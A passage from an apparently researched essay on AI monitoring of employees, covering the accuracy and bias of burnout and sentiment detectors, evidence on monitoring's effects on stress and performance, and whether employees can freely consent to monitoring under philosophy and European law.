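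The researchers compared the model with simply guessing each person's usual answer every time. On a scale from 0 to 6, the model's average squared error was 0.78 and the simple guess's was 0.85, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.88 and 0.92 points. Nearly all of the accuracy came from knowing each person's usual answer, which the researchers had learned by asking. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the computer log also left out meetings and anything else that happened away from the screen.

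Tracking a person's activity over a longer period may give earlier warning of burnout. In *BurnRiSc*, Sanko, Tian and Guizani (2026) studied people who maintain open-source software publicly on GitHub. Their system combines 14 signals into a risk score, comparing each signal with that person's past. The signals include work outside their usual hours, falling output, flatter language and a shift from "we" to "I". Of the ten contributors in the sample who had publicly disclosed burnout, six had risk scores that stayed high 6 to 15 months before the disclosure.

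Six months would be long enough to hire help or reduce someone's workload, so this is early evidence of a possible benefit. But the researchers fitted the weights of 14 signals to ten burnout cases, so the pattern they found could easily fit those ten people and nobody else. The method also requires three years of history, so it could not cover a new employee. It catches eight of the ten cases if a brief peak counts as well as a sustained rise, and all ten if a rise at any earlier time counts, but looser rules also tend to catch more people who are fine. Sanko and colleagues say a high score is a reason to check in on someone, not a diagnosis.

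A headline accuracy figure may not reveal what the developers counted as a correct answer. *Cyber Exodus* (2026) tested whether a language model could recognise work-related distress in posts from online cybersecurity communities. The model classified 72 of 82 posts correctly (87.8 per cent), and a much simpler program that counted words got 69 right. Both results measure agreement with labels that the researchers had assigned by reading the posts. They show that software can find posts that sound distressed, which is useful for a study of online discussion, but not how often the writers were distressed or how many distressed people wrote something cheerful.

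### Employees whom the software misreads

An average error rate can hide much higher rates for some employees, and errors may begin with the transcript. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested five leading commercial systems on interviews with Americans and found an average word error rate of 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved a good deal since, so these figures are out of date, but mistakes in a transcript still carry over into any sentiment score computed from it.

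Disability can cause stranger errors. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) reported that OpenAI's Whisper software invented phrases or whole sentences in about 1 per cent of the recordings tested. This happened more often with speakers who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, partly because they pause for longer. Parkinson's disease can reduce facial movement, so software that uses such movement to measure engagement would probably underrate how engaged someone with the disease is.

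Much of the evidence about autistic employees concerns human observers rather than software. A 2016 study by Rebecca Brewer and colleagues found that both autistic and non-autistic observers recognised autistic participants' emotional expressions less well than other participants'. Software trained on observers' labels probably learns the same mistakes, though this is an inference from how developers train it. Rules about attention are a more obvious problem, because Read AI's engagement estimate falls when someone looks away from the screen, and many autistic people listen better when they look away.

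Researchers disagree about how much facial expressions differ between cultures. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* identified 28 patterns of facial movement with distinct meanings and found that people in six countries interpreted many of them similarly, including those for anger, boredom and concentration. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study in northern Tanzania, found little evidence that people recognize emotions the same way everywhere. Japanese participants in the study of 45,231 videos had subtler expressions. Such smaller differences may matter more to an international company, because a scale tuned to Americans could rate a Japanese team as less enthusiastic about the same news.

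In the study by Li and colleagues, human readers did somewhat better when they shared the writer's age group, gender and race, but giving language models this information improved their labels only marginally. An employer who gave a monitoring system these protected characteristics would gain very little accuracy.

### What a burnout flag is worth

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and 5 per cent of them, or 50 people, are burned out. Its burnout detector correctly flags 80 per cent of these, or 40 people, and misses the other 10. It also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the 950 employees who are not burned out, or 95 people. The manager receives 135 names, of which only 40, or about 30 per cent, belong to people who are burned out.

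Most of the people on the list are not burned out. The company has nineteen times as many healthy employees as burned-out ones, so even a small error rate among the healthy adds more names than a high detection rate among the burned-out. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The detector is right about 895 people out of 1,000, so its maker could advertise it as 89.5 per cent accurate, even though a program that never flagged anyone would be 95 per cent accurate.

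A flagged employee still has a 30 per cent chance of being burned out, compared with 5 per cent for employees overall. That may justify an easy and harmless response, such as reviewing the workload of everyone on the list. It doesn't justify telling a named person that they seem unwell, still less withholding a promotion. A manager who passed over everyone on the list for promotion would be wrong about 95 people and would punish the other 40 for needing help. The detector also missed ten burned-out employees, and their manager may wrongly take the absence of a flag as a sign that they are coping.

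These proportions depend heavily on the assumed rates of burnout and false flags. If 20 per cent of the staff were burned out, the same detector would flag 160 people correctly and 80 wrongly, so two thirds of those flagged would be burned out. If 5 per cent were burned out, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 4 per cent of healthy employees, rather than 10, for half of those flagged to be burned out.

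Repeated scoring makes the problem worse. If the detector ran every month and its errors were independent, about 72 per cent of healthy employees would receive at least one false flag within a year (1 minus 0.9 to the twelfth power). In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as someone who writes tersely and works late by choice. A manager might easily treat each repeated flag as new evidence.

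Unequal error rates have the same effect. Suppose the way a group of 100 employees speak leads the detector to flag a quarter of the healthy ones. If 5 of the 100 are burned out, it catches 4 and wrongly flags about 24 others, so only one flag in seven is right, but all the flags look the same to the manager.

### Stress, satisfaction and performance

Employers usually justify monitoring by saying that it improves work, so the most important question is whether it does. Two teams have combined the results of earlier studies in meta-analyses. An early version of one, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), found that workers viewed monitoring more positively when it was open and less invasive. The version published in 2022 covered 94 samples with 23,461 people. It found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance,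 and found that monitoring raises stress whatever form it takes.

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) reached similar conclusions from 70 samples, some of which were probably the same. It reports each result as a correlation from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. Counterproductive behaviour here includes wasting company resources, loafing and mistreating colleagues.

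| Outcome | Samples | People | All studies | Field | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | – | – |

The average harms are small. A correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress means, roughly, that a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. In field studies, this rises to about 59%. Laboratory experiments found no effect on stress, perhaps because the participants were students doing short tasks, such as sorting pegs for five minutes, and had no job at risk. In both settings, the results for performance were too close to zero to show a gain or a loss.

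Field studies are more realistic, but most did not assign workers to monitoring at random. Employers may choose to monitor jobs that are already stressful, or watch more closely where staff misbehave, and either practice would produce such correlations even if monitoring had no effect. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, and the field studies concentrate on call centres, where the work is standardised. Applying the averages to Marta's situation therefore requires extrapolation.

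Differences within the data are more useful to an employer than the averages. The correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.25 where workers also had performance targets and −0.08 where they did not. The correlation with stress was 0.27 where the monitoring system gave workers feedback and close to zero where it did not. Adding feedback may therefore not make monitoring easier on workers, although the feedback category probably includes many systems that mainly told people they were behind. Siegel and colleagues had too few studies of monitoring meant for employees' own development to say how it affects stress or satisfaction.

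### Where monitoring has helped

Monitoring can succeed in some cases even if its average effect is near zero. Siegel and colleagues cite a field experiment in which airline captains used less fuel, especially when they had a target to meet. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that adopted software that checks till records for signs of theft. Theft fell and sales rose, mainly because existing staff changed their behaviour.

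Kalischko and Riedl (2021), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, list productivity, better planning and worker safety among the possible benefits of monitoring. In a 2023 review of 57 studies, Elisa Giacosa and colleagues found mixed results, according to GlobalSpec's *Does tracking your employees actually make them more productive?*. In some studies, workers who knew they were being observed felt more motivated and valued having an objective measure of their work. In others, they performed worse, possibly in retaliation.

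The software measured the captains' fuel use and the restaurant staff's missing payments, which cost the employer money and were under the workers' direct control. Most people in meetings aren't measured on a result like that. Talk time isn't itself a cost or a loss, and an employee who talks more to improve a dashboard score may only make the meeting longer.

### Ideas under an AI monitor

The closest experiments to a monitored meeting took place on Zoom. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) put groups of American students in breakout rooms and asked them to invent themes for an amusement park. They told some groups that an AI would monitor and evaluate them in real time, and the others that a research assistant would. The supposed AI was just an extra Zoom account called "AI Technology Feed", which appeared in the meeting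 much as a notetaker does. After three minutes, every group heard that it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then had five minutes to think of attractions alone.

In a study of 157 students, those supposedly monitored by an AI produced 6.1 ideas on average, compared with 8.4 for those monitored by a human. When invited to comment on the study, 31 per cent of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 7 per cent of the other group. One student complained that the AI's message had made the situation "more stressful and less creative".

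In the first version, the human monitor spoke to the students while the AI sent text, and the AI also stayed in the room longer. Schlund and Zitek removed both differences in a second version with 117 students. The gap was smaller, but the AI group still produced fewer ideas (6.2 against 7.7). This version also measured autonomy, which was lower in the AI group. Lower autonomy seemed to account for the group's extra complaints, but it did not explain why they produced fewer ideas, and the reason is still unknown.

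In a further experiment, Schlund and Zitek tested whether the stated purpose of monitoring matters. They asked 814 adults to imagine selling products by phone while an algorithm or a person analysed a sample of their calls, either to evaluate their performance or to give them feedback for their development. When the purpose was evaluation, people felt less autonomy under the algorithm than under a person (2.5 against 2.9 on a seven-point scale). When the purpose was development, people felt more autonomy under both, and the difference disappeared. Intentions to quit were also lower when the purpose was development, falling from 5.2 to 4.3 under the algorithm.

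This is encouraging for systems that show their feedback only to the employee, but the participants were imagining a job from a short description. Real employees learn within a few months whether their "development" scores appear in appraisals. The Zoom experiments had no unmonitored group, so they show that people reacted worse to an AI than to a person, but not how many ideas the students would have had with nobody watching.

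Evidence that recording makes people speak less freely at work is indirect. Counting people's ideas for amusement parks captures some loss of spontaneity, but it doesn't show whether an employee would still call a deadline unrealistic or admit a mistake. Outside work, Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after the 2013 revelations about American government surveillance, but his study concerned reading rather than speech, and monitoring by a state rather than an employer. Schlund and Zitek quote a student whose experience is closer to that of a scored video call. An algorithm monitored her exams, and she said she tried "to become like a mannequin" for fear that it would misinterpret her movements.

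Losing the context of one's work seems to matter outside the laboratory too. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) surveyed 435 European online workers in three waves for *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*. They argue that whether these workers comply with algorithmic surveillance or resist it depends partly on how far it strips their work of context. The workers did piecework through internet platforms, so they could leave a client more easily than an office worker can leave a boss. But office workers are also measured by numbers that leave out the reasons behind them.

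### A curtain on the factory floor

People who can't leave often hide what they do, and hiding takes effort. The best evidence of this comes from a Chinese factory that was then the world's second-largest producer of mobile phones. For *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) placed Chinese-born students undercover on its assembly lines, which managers could see from across the floor. The students learned that workers had found better ways to do the job but hid them whenever a manager was in sight, because explaining an unofficial method was more trouble than it was worth.

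One worker said the line could be far more productive with curtains around it. To test this, Bernstein chose two of the sixteen lines at random, each with a day and a night shift, and had curtains hung around them for five months. Average output on those lines rose from 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour, about 11 per cent, while the other lines stayed at around 218. The gain was about 7 per cent in a stricter analysis that allowed for lasting differences between lines.

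Workers sometimes improve because they know that someone is studying them. Bernstein could largely rule this out because output also rose on the night shift, which believed that the curtains were there for the day shift. Interviews suggested that output rose because workers behind the curtain moved between stations to clear bottlenecks, learned each other's jobs and tried out new methods before showing them to management.

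Bernstein's curtains hid how people worked, but computers still counted every unit and defect, and engineers could still see when a line stopped. Workers had privacy only as a group, since everyone inside the curtain could see everyone else.

Office workers also find ways to evade monitoring. In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over allegations that they had faked keyboard activity to appear busy. Employees who know that a notetaker scores engagement can learn to nod at the camera, which raises their scores but makes them less meaningful. If they know that it records everything, they can save awkward questions for the corridor, and even a complete transcript of the meeting won't include them.

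Bernstein's result would suggest judging a project team by whether the project works, and not monitoring its meetings. But this extrapolates from two assembly lines, where finished units are easy to count, to work whose results may take a year to appear. Managers measure meetings partly because they can't yet measure the results, and hiding meetings from managers doesn't solve that problem.

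## Can an employee freely consent to monitoring by an employer?

An employer that can't show that monitoring improves the work can still argue that the staff agreed to it. This would be a strong defence, because consent can permit acts that would otherwise be wrong, such as a surgeon cutting into a patient or a friend reading someone's diary. A person gives informed consent when they agree voluntarily, understand what they are agreeing to and can refuse. If Marta had given it for the notetaker, much of the case against the notetaker would no longer apply. Many employees sign forms that appear to record informed consent.

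### Permission, notice and staying in the job

The idea comes from medicine and medical research. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 book on the subject, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp list the five elements that most writers look for. In Marta's case they would be:

- disclosure: her employer tells her what the notetaker records, what it infers and who sees the results;
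- understanding: she grasps what this means for her;
- voluntariness: she decides without someone else controlling the decision;
- competence: she is capable of making a decision of this kind;
- consent: she actually gives permission.

Faden and Beauchamp think the list works better as a checklist for institutions than as a definition of informed consent. A doctor who undergoes a familiar procedure can give informed consent without anyone disclosing anything, and so could an engineer who built the notetaker. Under their own definition, a person gives informed consent by intentionally authorising someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. They wrote it for patients and research subjects, but it applies to employees without much difficulty.

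Someone who authorises an act uses their own right to let another person proceed, and accepts some responsibility for what follows. Going along with the act is not enough. A child who holds still while the school principal spanks him has submitted without giving permission.

Faden and Beauchamp separate this from a second, institutional meaning, in which consent is whatever satisfies the rules. Hospital staff who talk of "consenting the patient" mean getting a signature. Either kind of consent can exist without the other. In one of their examples, a nineteen-year-old decides after careful thought to give her injured twin a kidney, in a state where nobody under twenty-one can legally consent to surgery. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. Employment more often produces the reverse, a valid signature without authorisation, as when Marta clicked through the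 monitoring policy along with her other first-morning tasks.

Notice is a weaker requirement than consent, because the employer tells people that they are monitored without asking their permission. Since 2022, New York State has required private employers that monitor email, phone calls or internet use to tell new employees in writing and to get a written acknowledgement. The signature shows that the employee received the notice, and refusing to sign would not stop the monitoring. Notice is still useful because people can't object to monitoring they don't know about, and a banner announcing that a recording has started at least lets them choose their words.

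American employers often treat employees who have received a policy as having accepted it, and courts sometimes agree if the policy is clear. *Employee Privacy Rights* (2026) discusses *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency*, in which New Jersey's highest court protected an employee's personal emails to her lawyer even though she had opened them on a company laptop. The court refused to find meaningful consent in an unclear or very broad monitoring policy. A better-drafted policy would have removed the ambiguity, but the company still would not have asked her whether she agreed to be monitored.

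Some employers argue that employees who stay have tacitly consented to monitoring, since anyone who found it unacceptable would have left. Arnet (2026), in *Employee Monitoring and Your New AI Supervisor*, replies that almost any practice could pass that test. He adds that people often can't leave because the labour market is slow, there are few employers nearby, or the whole industry monitors. According to Arnet, almost 80 per cent of American firms have some kind of monitoring software. If that is right, many people who quit over monitoring would only find another monitored job.

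Even when employees can easily leave, staying shows only that they prefer the whole job to the alternatives, not that they agree to every term. Meta employees who petitioned against the tracking of their computers kept working there, but it would be strange to say that they had therefore consented to it. Arnet reports that the company responded to the pushback with, among other things, thirty-minute breaks from the tracking.

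### The argument that employees cannot consent

Suppose, then, that the employer does ask, clearly and separately. Many people think an employee's yes would still be worth little, for the following reasons:

1. The employer controls the employee's livelihood.
2. So refusing the employer's request costs the employee something, or the employee fears that it will.
3. Someone who agrees in order to avoid such a cost does not agree voluntarily.
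4. Agreement that is not voluntary gives no permission.

If all this is true, an employer that relies on its employees' agreement is monitoring them without permission.

Employers control their employees' livelihoods, though to very different degrees. An American who loses a job may also lose health insurance, and a foreign engineer may lose the right to stay in the country. An employer may threaten to dismiss staff who refuse monitoring, or staff may worry about dismissal without any threat. These two situations need separate treatment because the employer's conduct is different.

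The weakest step in the argument is the inference that consent is involuntary because refusing has bad consequences. People often agree to things to avoid bad consequences. A tenant may sign a lease because the alternative is having nowhere to live, and the lease is usually valid. The argument needs an account of which consequences make an agreement involuntary, and philosophers have looked for one mainly in the theory of coercion.

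### Threats and offers

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" began the modern debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion* reduces his account to six conditions. Marta's manager coerces her into accepting the notetaker if all six are met. The manager must want to keep her from refusing and must make a claim to her. The claim must be that refusing will bring a consequence that makes it worse for her than agreeing. Marta must find the claim credible, she must not refuse, and avoiding the consequence must be part of her reason.

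Offers have much the same structure as threats, since both attach a consequence to refusing. A travel agent, for example, will supply a holiday only if the customer pays. Nozick distinguished the two by comparing them with a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. A threat leaves someone worse off than that baseline, and an offer doesn't. But "expected" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

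Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) uses the moral baseline throughout. On this account, a proposal is coercive if it would leave someone worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Coercion*, illustrates the appeal of such views with two statements an employer might make. "Sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercive, while "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" seems not to be, although both threaten the employee with the loss of the same job.

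An employer who says "Accept the meeting scores or I will fire you" is making a wrongful threat if it isn't entitled to make the scores a condition of the job. A bank may require its traders to accept recorded phone lines, so dismissing a trader who refuses is like dismissing one who won't work, and the bank hardly needs the trader's consent. But if an employer isn't entitled to score people's charisma, the threat is wrongful and consent given under it is worthless. The employee's signature doesn't settle either case, because someone must first work out whether the monitoring is justified by the kinds of reasons that justify logging file access or searching messages after a harassment complaint.

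Critics accuse moralised theories of circularity because they explain a wrong by assuming one. That circularity is a problem for an employer that hopes to rely on consent instead of justifying its monitoring. Whether an employee's consent counts as free may also depend on the setting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer allowed for several baselines, depending on what is at issue. An American court asking what an employer may legally do to an employee it can dismiss at will could therefore use a different baseline from a philosopher asking what the employer owes that employee.

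Consent matters in a middle group of cases, where an employer may reasonably offer monitoring but has no strong reason to demand it. Private coaching on how much someone talks in meetings is one example. If Marta agrees to the coaching and was free to refuse, it is a service to her. Otherwise, it is an intrusion.

### Three employees

Ines designs computer chips, and recruiters call her every month. Her employer tells her to accept meeting scores or leave. Even if this threat is wrongful, leaving is a reasonable alternative for her. If she accepts, she probably doesn't much mind, and her consent looks as good as that in most commercial contracts. But in *Consent in Contracts of Employment* (2023), the labour lawyers Maayan Niezna and Guy Davidov warn against reading too much into a high salary, because well-paid employees also work under the employer's daily authority and face real barriers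 to leaving. If Ines's employer sponsors her visa, as is the case for four of the people suing Meta, her scarce skills may be worth much less to her than they seem.

Tomas is two months into a six-month probation. His manager asks whether anyone on the team objects to talk-time scores and sincerely says they are entirely voluntary. Tomas says he is fine with them. On Nozick's account, nobody has coerced him, because nobody has told him he will be penalized for refusing. But in four months the same manager will decide whether he keeps his job, and may not have to give much of a reason.

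It is disputed whether fear of this kind makes consent invalid. Kiener describes similar arguments about people whose families expect them to donate a kidney, and about prisoners who feel unable to refuse anything their guards propose. The manager can set that dispute aside, though, because there is a simpler problem. Tomas might well have said yes even if he minded, so the manager can't tell from his answer whether he does. Promising not to hold a refusal against him doesn't help much, because he can't check whether the promise is kept. It would help more if he could answer without the manager seeing his response.

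At Priya's job interview, the company tells her that software scores all its sales calls, and she signs the contract anyway. If she had turned the job down, she would have been no worse off than before, so on most theories of coercion the company has made her an offer rather than a threat. Her consent seems freer than that of Tomas, who already has a job to lose.

Some philosophers think that even a job offer can coerce. David Zimmerman argued that it does when workers would strongly prefer some feasible alternative and the owners of capital keep them from having it. According to Scott Anderson's survey *Coercive Wage Offers*, Lawrence Alexander replied that owners could always give their capital to the workers, who would presumably prefer that, so Zimmerman's test would count practically every job offer as coercive and fail to pick out the bad ones. G. A. Cohen's point about groups is less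 vulnerable to this objection. He argued that workers can be individually free to escape a condition but collectively unfree, because there isn't room for all of them to escape. If one sales firm in five doesn't score calls, Priya may be able to hold out for a job there, but not everyone in her profession can do the same.

A fairer worry about Priya is how much she agreed to. In *Employee Monitoring and Computer Technology* (2000), the philosopher Adam Moore accepts that employees may trade some privacy for pay or time off. He treats the resulting obligations as only presumptively binding, because the parties may have made the deal under unfair conditions. But Priya agreed only to the scoring of her sales calls that the company described at her interview. In *Drug Testing and Privacy in the Workplace* (2012), Moore adds that giving someone access to information doesn't justify every later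 use of it. If the company wants to start scoring her internal meetings a year later, it has to ask again. By then she is an employee with rent to pay, and her position is much closer to Tomas's.

### Would the argument void every employment contract?

An obvious objection is that employees are just as dependent on their employer when they agree to their salaries, hours and job titles. If dependence made their consent to monitoring worthless, it would make their agreement to those terms worthless too, and few people believe that.

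The objection defeats a version of the argument in which consent counts either fully or not at all. Niezna and Davidov instead propose a continuum between free choice and coercion, with employment often nearer the coercive end than commercial contracts are. Labour law already works roughly like this. An employee cannot agree to work for less than the minimum wage, but can go to a tribunal to enforce an employer's promise to pay more than the minimum. British workers can also agree to exceed the legal limit on weekly hours, but they can cancel the agreement by giving notice, and the employer may not punish anyone for refusing to agree.

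Niezna and Davidov want more arrangements of this kind, which combine procedures that make free and informed consent more likely with limits on what an employee's consent can permit. They are careful not to argue for giving consent a bigger role in labour law than it already has.

The two agreements also differ in who would suffer if they were voided. Priya would lose her claim to be paid if her salary agreement were voided, but if her agreement to have her meetings scored were voided, she would lose only the scores, and her employer would need a better justification for the scoring. A court or regulator can therefore distrust the agreement on monitoring without casting doubt on the agreement on pay.

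Limits on what consent can permit also match a common intuition. Moore imagines a country where employers randomly test staff for obesity, with blood samples and nude weigh-ins under observation, and defend the practice with studies linking weight to accidents and health costs. Few readers would think it made much difference if every employee had signed a consent form. Moore himself uses the example to argue that obesity testing and workplace drug testing are, for the most part, either both justified or both unjustified.

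The four-step argument therefore supports only the modest conclusion that an employee's agreement is rarely enough by itself to justify monitoring. Agreement can still count in favor of monitoring, and it counts for more where refusing is easy.

### What nobody can disclose in advance

Even if Ines, whose consent was the most convincing, reads every word of the policy, she may not know what she is agreeing to, because her employer may not know either.

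Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum make this case in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014). They begin with an older problem, which they call the transparency paradox. A privacy notice short enough to read leaves out the details that matter, and one that includes them would confuse even experts. Pooled data adds a worse problem, because much of its value lies in uses that nobody has thought of yet, and a company can't describe those uses when it asks for consent. In 2023, an employer might have asked to store meeting transcripts so that people could look up decisions. Three years later, it can give the same transcripts to a language model and ask who sounds likely to resign.

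Barocas and Nissenbaum also argue that a company can use what a few people disclose about themselves to estimate the same information about people who refuse to disclose it. They call this the tyranny of the minority. The American retailer Target, for example, looked at the purchases of customers who had signed up to its baby shower registry, found the shopping habits that went with pregnancy, and searched for the same habits among its other customers.

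Suppose 60 of a company's 1,000 employees let it link their answers to a wellbeing survey with their calendars and email metadata. If the company finds a pattern in this data that goes with low mood, it can look for the same pattern in the other 940, whose metadata it already holds. The more representative the 60 are of the staff, the less the others are protected by refusing to answer the survey.

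How serious this is depends on how well such patterns transfer from one person to another. The evidence so far suggests that patterns in mood don't transfer very well. The model in the desk study by Yu and colleagues relied mostly on people's own earlier answers, which it wouldn't have for someone who refuses the survey. For now, refusing the survey probably does prevent an accurate estimate of someone's mood, but a manager could still believe an inaccurate one.

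An employer can't list everything it might one day infer, but it can partly solve the problem of future uses by promising to infer only what is on the list and to ask employees again before adding anything. The transparency paradox limits this solution because the list has to be short enough to read, and a short list is accurate only if the monitoring is narrow.

Barocas and Nissenbaum want to keep consent as the last safeguard, though in data protection it has often been the only one. Their model is medical research, where a patient sees the consent form only after an ethics board has decided that the study is worth its risks.

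### Fifteen people discuss Amellio

For *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, Chowdhary and colleagues (2023) discussed these difficulties with 15 people from ten organisations in the United States, Britain, Canada and India, recruited in August 2022. The researchers sought managers, lawyers, policymakers, AI developers, and people who had negotiated privacy with someone more powerful, such as union organisers and patient advocates. Participants met on Microsoft Teams in six focus groups of about 90 minutes, though last-minute rescheduling reduced the sixth to an interview with one person.

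The researchers asked participants to imagine that their employer had introduced Amellio, a fictional app that collects data from a work computer and a wearable sensor and tells users about their wellbeing. In the scenario, nobody has to use the app, but managers encourage it. The participants saw a vague consent screen, then sketches of three improvements: a clearer screen with more choices, a "boundary-setting conversation" with a manager and one of the app's developers, and a government policy on employees' health data.

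Chowdhary and colleagues used FRIES as a common definition of consent. The American organisation Planned Parenthood uses this acronym to explain sexual consent. Under FRIES, consent should be freely given, reversible at any time, informed, enthusiastic and specific, so that agreeing to one thing doesn't mean agreeing to another. These criteria are more demanding than those of Faden and Beauchamp, who require authorisation but not enthusiasm.

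The researchers sorted the obstacles participants described into four groups and matched them with remedies from the discussions. The table gives the main ones.

| Obstacle | What participants described | Some proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's power | Employers own the devices and the data, put profit first, and control pay and (in the US) health insurance | Regulation, outside oversight, a clear purpose that benefits workers |
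| Effects of that power | Workers don't know their rights, can't negotiate, feel pressure to agree, and have little recourse | Opt-in, no penalty for refusing, time to think, group negotiation, ways to challenge misuse |
| Risks of the technology | Harmless-looking data can reveal sensitive things, and the inferences may be wrong or biased | Evidence that the app works, limits on what it collects and how long the company keeps it |
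| Design of the technology | The app asks once, explains too little, and offers all or nothing | Consent feature by feature, regular reminders, a visible way to say no |

One participant objected that the consent screen had no clear way to refuse, as though people who didn't agree would simply close the window. The same participant said that attending the boundary-setting conversation would amount to "outing yourself as someone with concerns". Another participant, who is autistic, would not raise concerns about the app with a manager if doing so might reveal their autism. This reluctance is a serious problem for any procedure that relies on employees to speak up to protect themselves.

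One participant, a former director of a charity, could imagine using such a tool as a benevolent employer. Another replied that a benevolent employer could give people $500 to spend on their health and never ask what they did with it. One thought a request would be coercive only if it singled someone out rather than going to all employees, while others felt that any request from a manager carried pressure. One participant favoured regulation because employers don't like lawsuits, but another doubted it because companies lie.

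Participants also disagreed about enthusiasm. Two said they often accept a service without enthusiasm, as a trade-off, and saw this as normal. At work, a manager's encouragement also makes it hard to tell real enthusiasm from politeness. The design remedies also had problems. People who build AI doubted that an app could always work with some of its data switched off, and one participant compared repeated requests to cookie banners, which people eventually click without reading.

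Chowdhary and colleagues leave open whether meaningful consent to this kind of technology is possible. They also acknowledge that their sample was narrow. The participants were all white or Asian and highly educated, with expertise in software, privacy or AI, and most worked in the technology industry. Warehouse and call-centre workers might raise different objections, and would probably have less power to act on them. Amellio was also imaginary, so nobody had to refuse a real manager. But if people this well informed felt unable to refuse, better information seems unlikely to solve the problem for everyone else.

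*It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a later study of workers and managers, found that workers thought they had little power over how employers currently use monitoring technology, but that both groups had similar ideas about how to improve it. Some workers wanted meaningful consent and the ability to opt out, along with hard limits on monitoring and more openness about its use. One participant wanted employers to delete the data within a year or at the end of a project. Niezna and Davidov similarly recommend combining consent with rules.

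Opinions like these can't show how many employees would refuse monitoring if they felt free to. An employer could find out fairly easily by asking half its staff in front of their managers and the other half anonymously, then comparing the number of refusals.

### Employee consent in European law

European regulators have largely accepted the argument from dependence. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, allows an organisation to use personal data only on one of six legal grounds, including consent. It defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of someone's wishes. Under Article 7, the organisation must be able to prove it obtained consent, must keep the request separate from other matters, and must let people withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. Article 7(4) also makes consent suspect if a contract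 depends on it and the data isn't necessary for the contract.

Recital 43, part of the law's explanatory preamble, adds that consent should not be a valid ground where there is "a clear imbalance" between the two sides, for example when one is a public authority. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applies the same reasoning to employers in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). The Board thinks it unlikely, for example, that an employee could respond freely to a request to switch on workplace cameras. It concludes that the legal ground for most uses of data at work "cannot and should not" be consent. Its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party (WP29), had already written that employees are "seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent".

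An employer that asks for consent anyway may be worse off than one that never asks. In 2019 the Greek regulator fined PwC Business Solutions €150,000, partly because the company had led employees to believe that it relied on their consent when it was using their data on another legal ground. An employee who consents under that impression thinks that refusing would have changed how the company used their data.

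The Board accepts employees' consent only in exceptional cases, where there are "no adverse consequences at all" whichever way they answer. It would reject the consent of Ines, the chip designer, because her employer threatened to dismiss her, whereas Wertheimer would accept it because she has somewhere else to work. Under the guidelines, even valid consent can't legitimise collecting data that is unnecessary for the stated purpose and fundamentally unfair.

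Under Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, an employee's consent may be voluntary where the employee gains a legal or economic advantage, or where both sides want the same thing. A typical advantage is permission to use the company's email for private messages. The problem of baselines arises again here, because what counts as an advantage can change over time. A bonus for accepting meeting scores is extra pay in its first year, but once nearly everyone has accepted and the bonus has become part of normal pay, refusing amounts to taking a pay cut.

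The Board gives a more modest example of valid consent. A film crew wants to shoot in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background. Those who do get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building until filming ends, and nobody penalises them.

Private coaching could meet this standard if Marta can switch it off, her manager can't see whether she has, and nothing else about her job depends on it. It is harder for a meeting transcript to meet the standard, because seven colleagues may want one, their remarks make little sense without hers, and she has no equivalent desk to move to.

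## Who has to agree when AI records or analyses a meeting?

An employer can leave one employee's calendar out of an analysis with little effect on anyone else, but that employee's part of a meeting is harder to leave out, because one transcript contains everyone's words and most remarks are replies to someone else's.

Suppose twelve people meet online to plan a product launch. Marta joins late, after the host has announced the notetaker. Tomas is still on probation. Farid works for a supplier, so he has no contract with the host's employer and has never seen its monitoring policy. For ten minutes the group discusses whether Ines, the chip designer, who isn't at the meeting, is holding up the project. Even if all twelve agree to the recording, Ines hasn't, and the transcript may be the only written record of their doubts about her.

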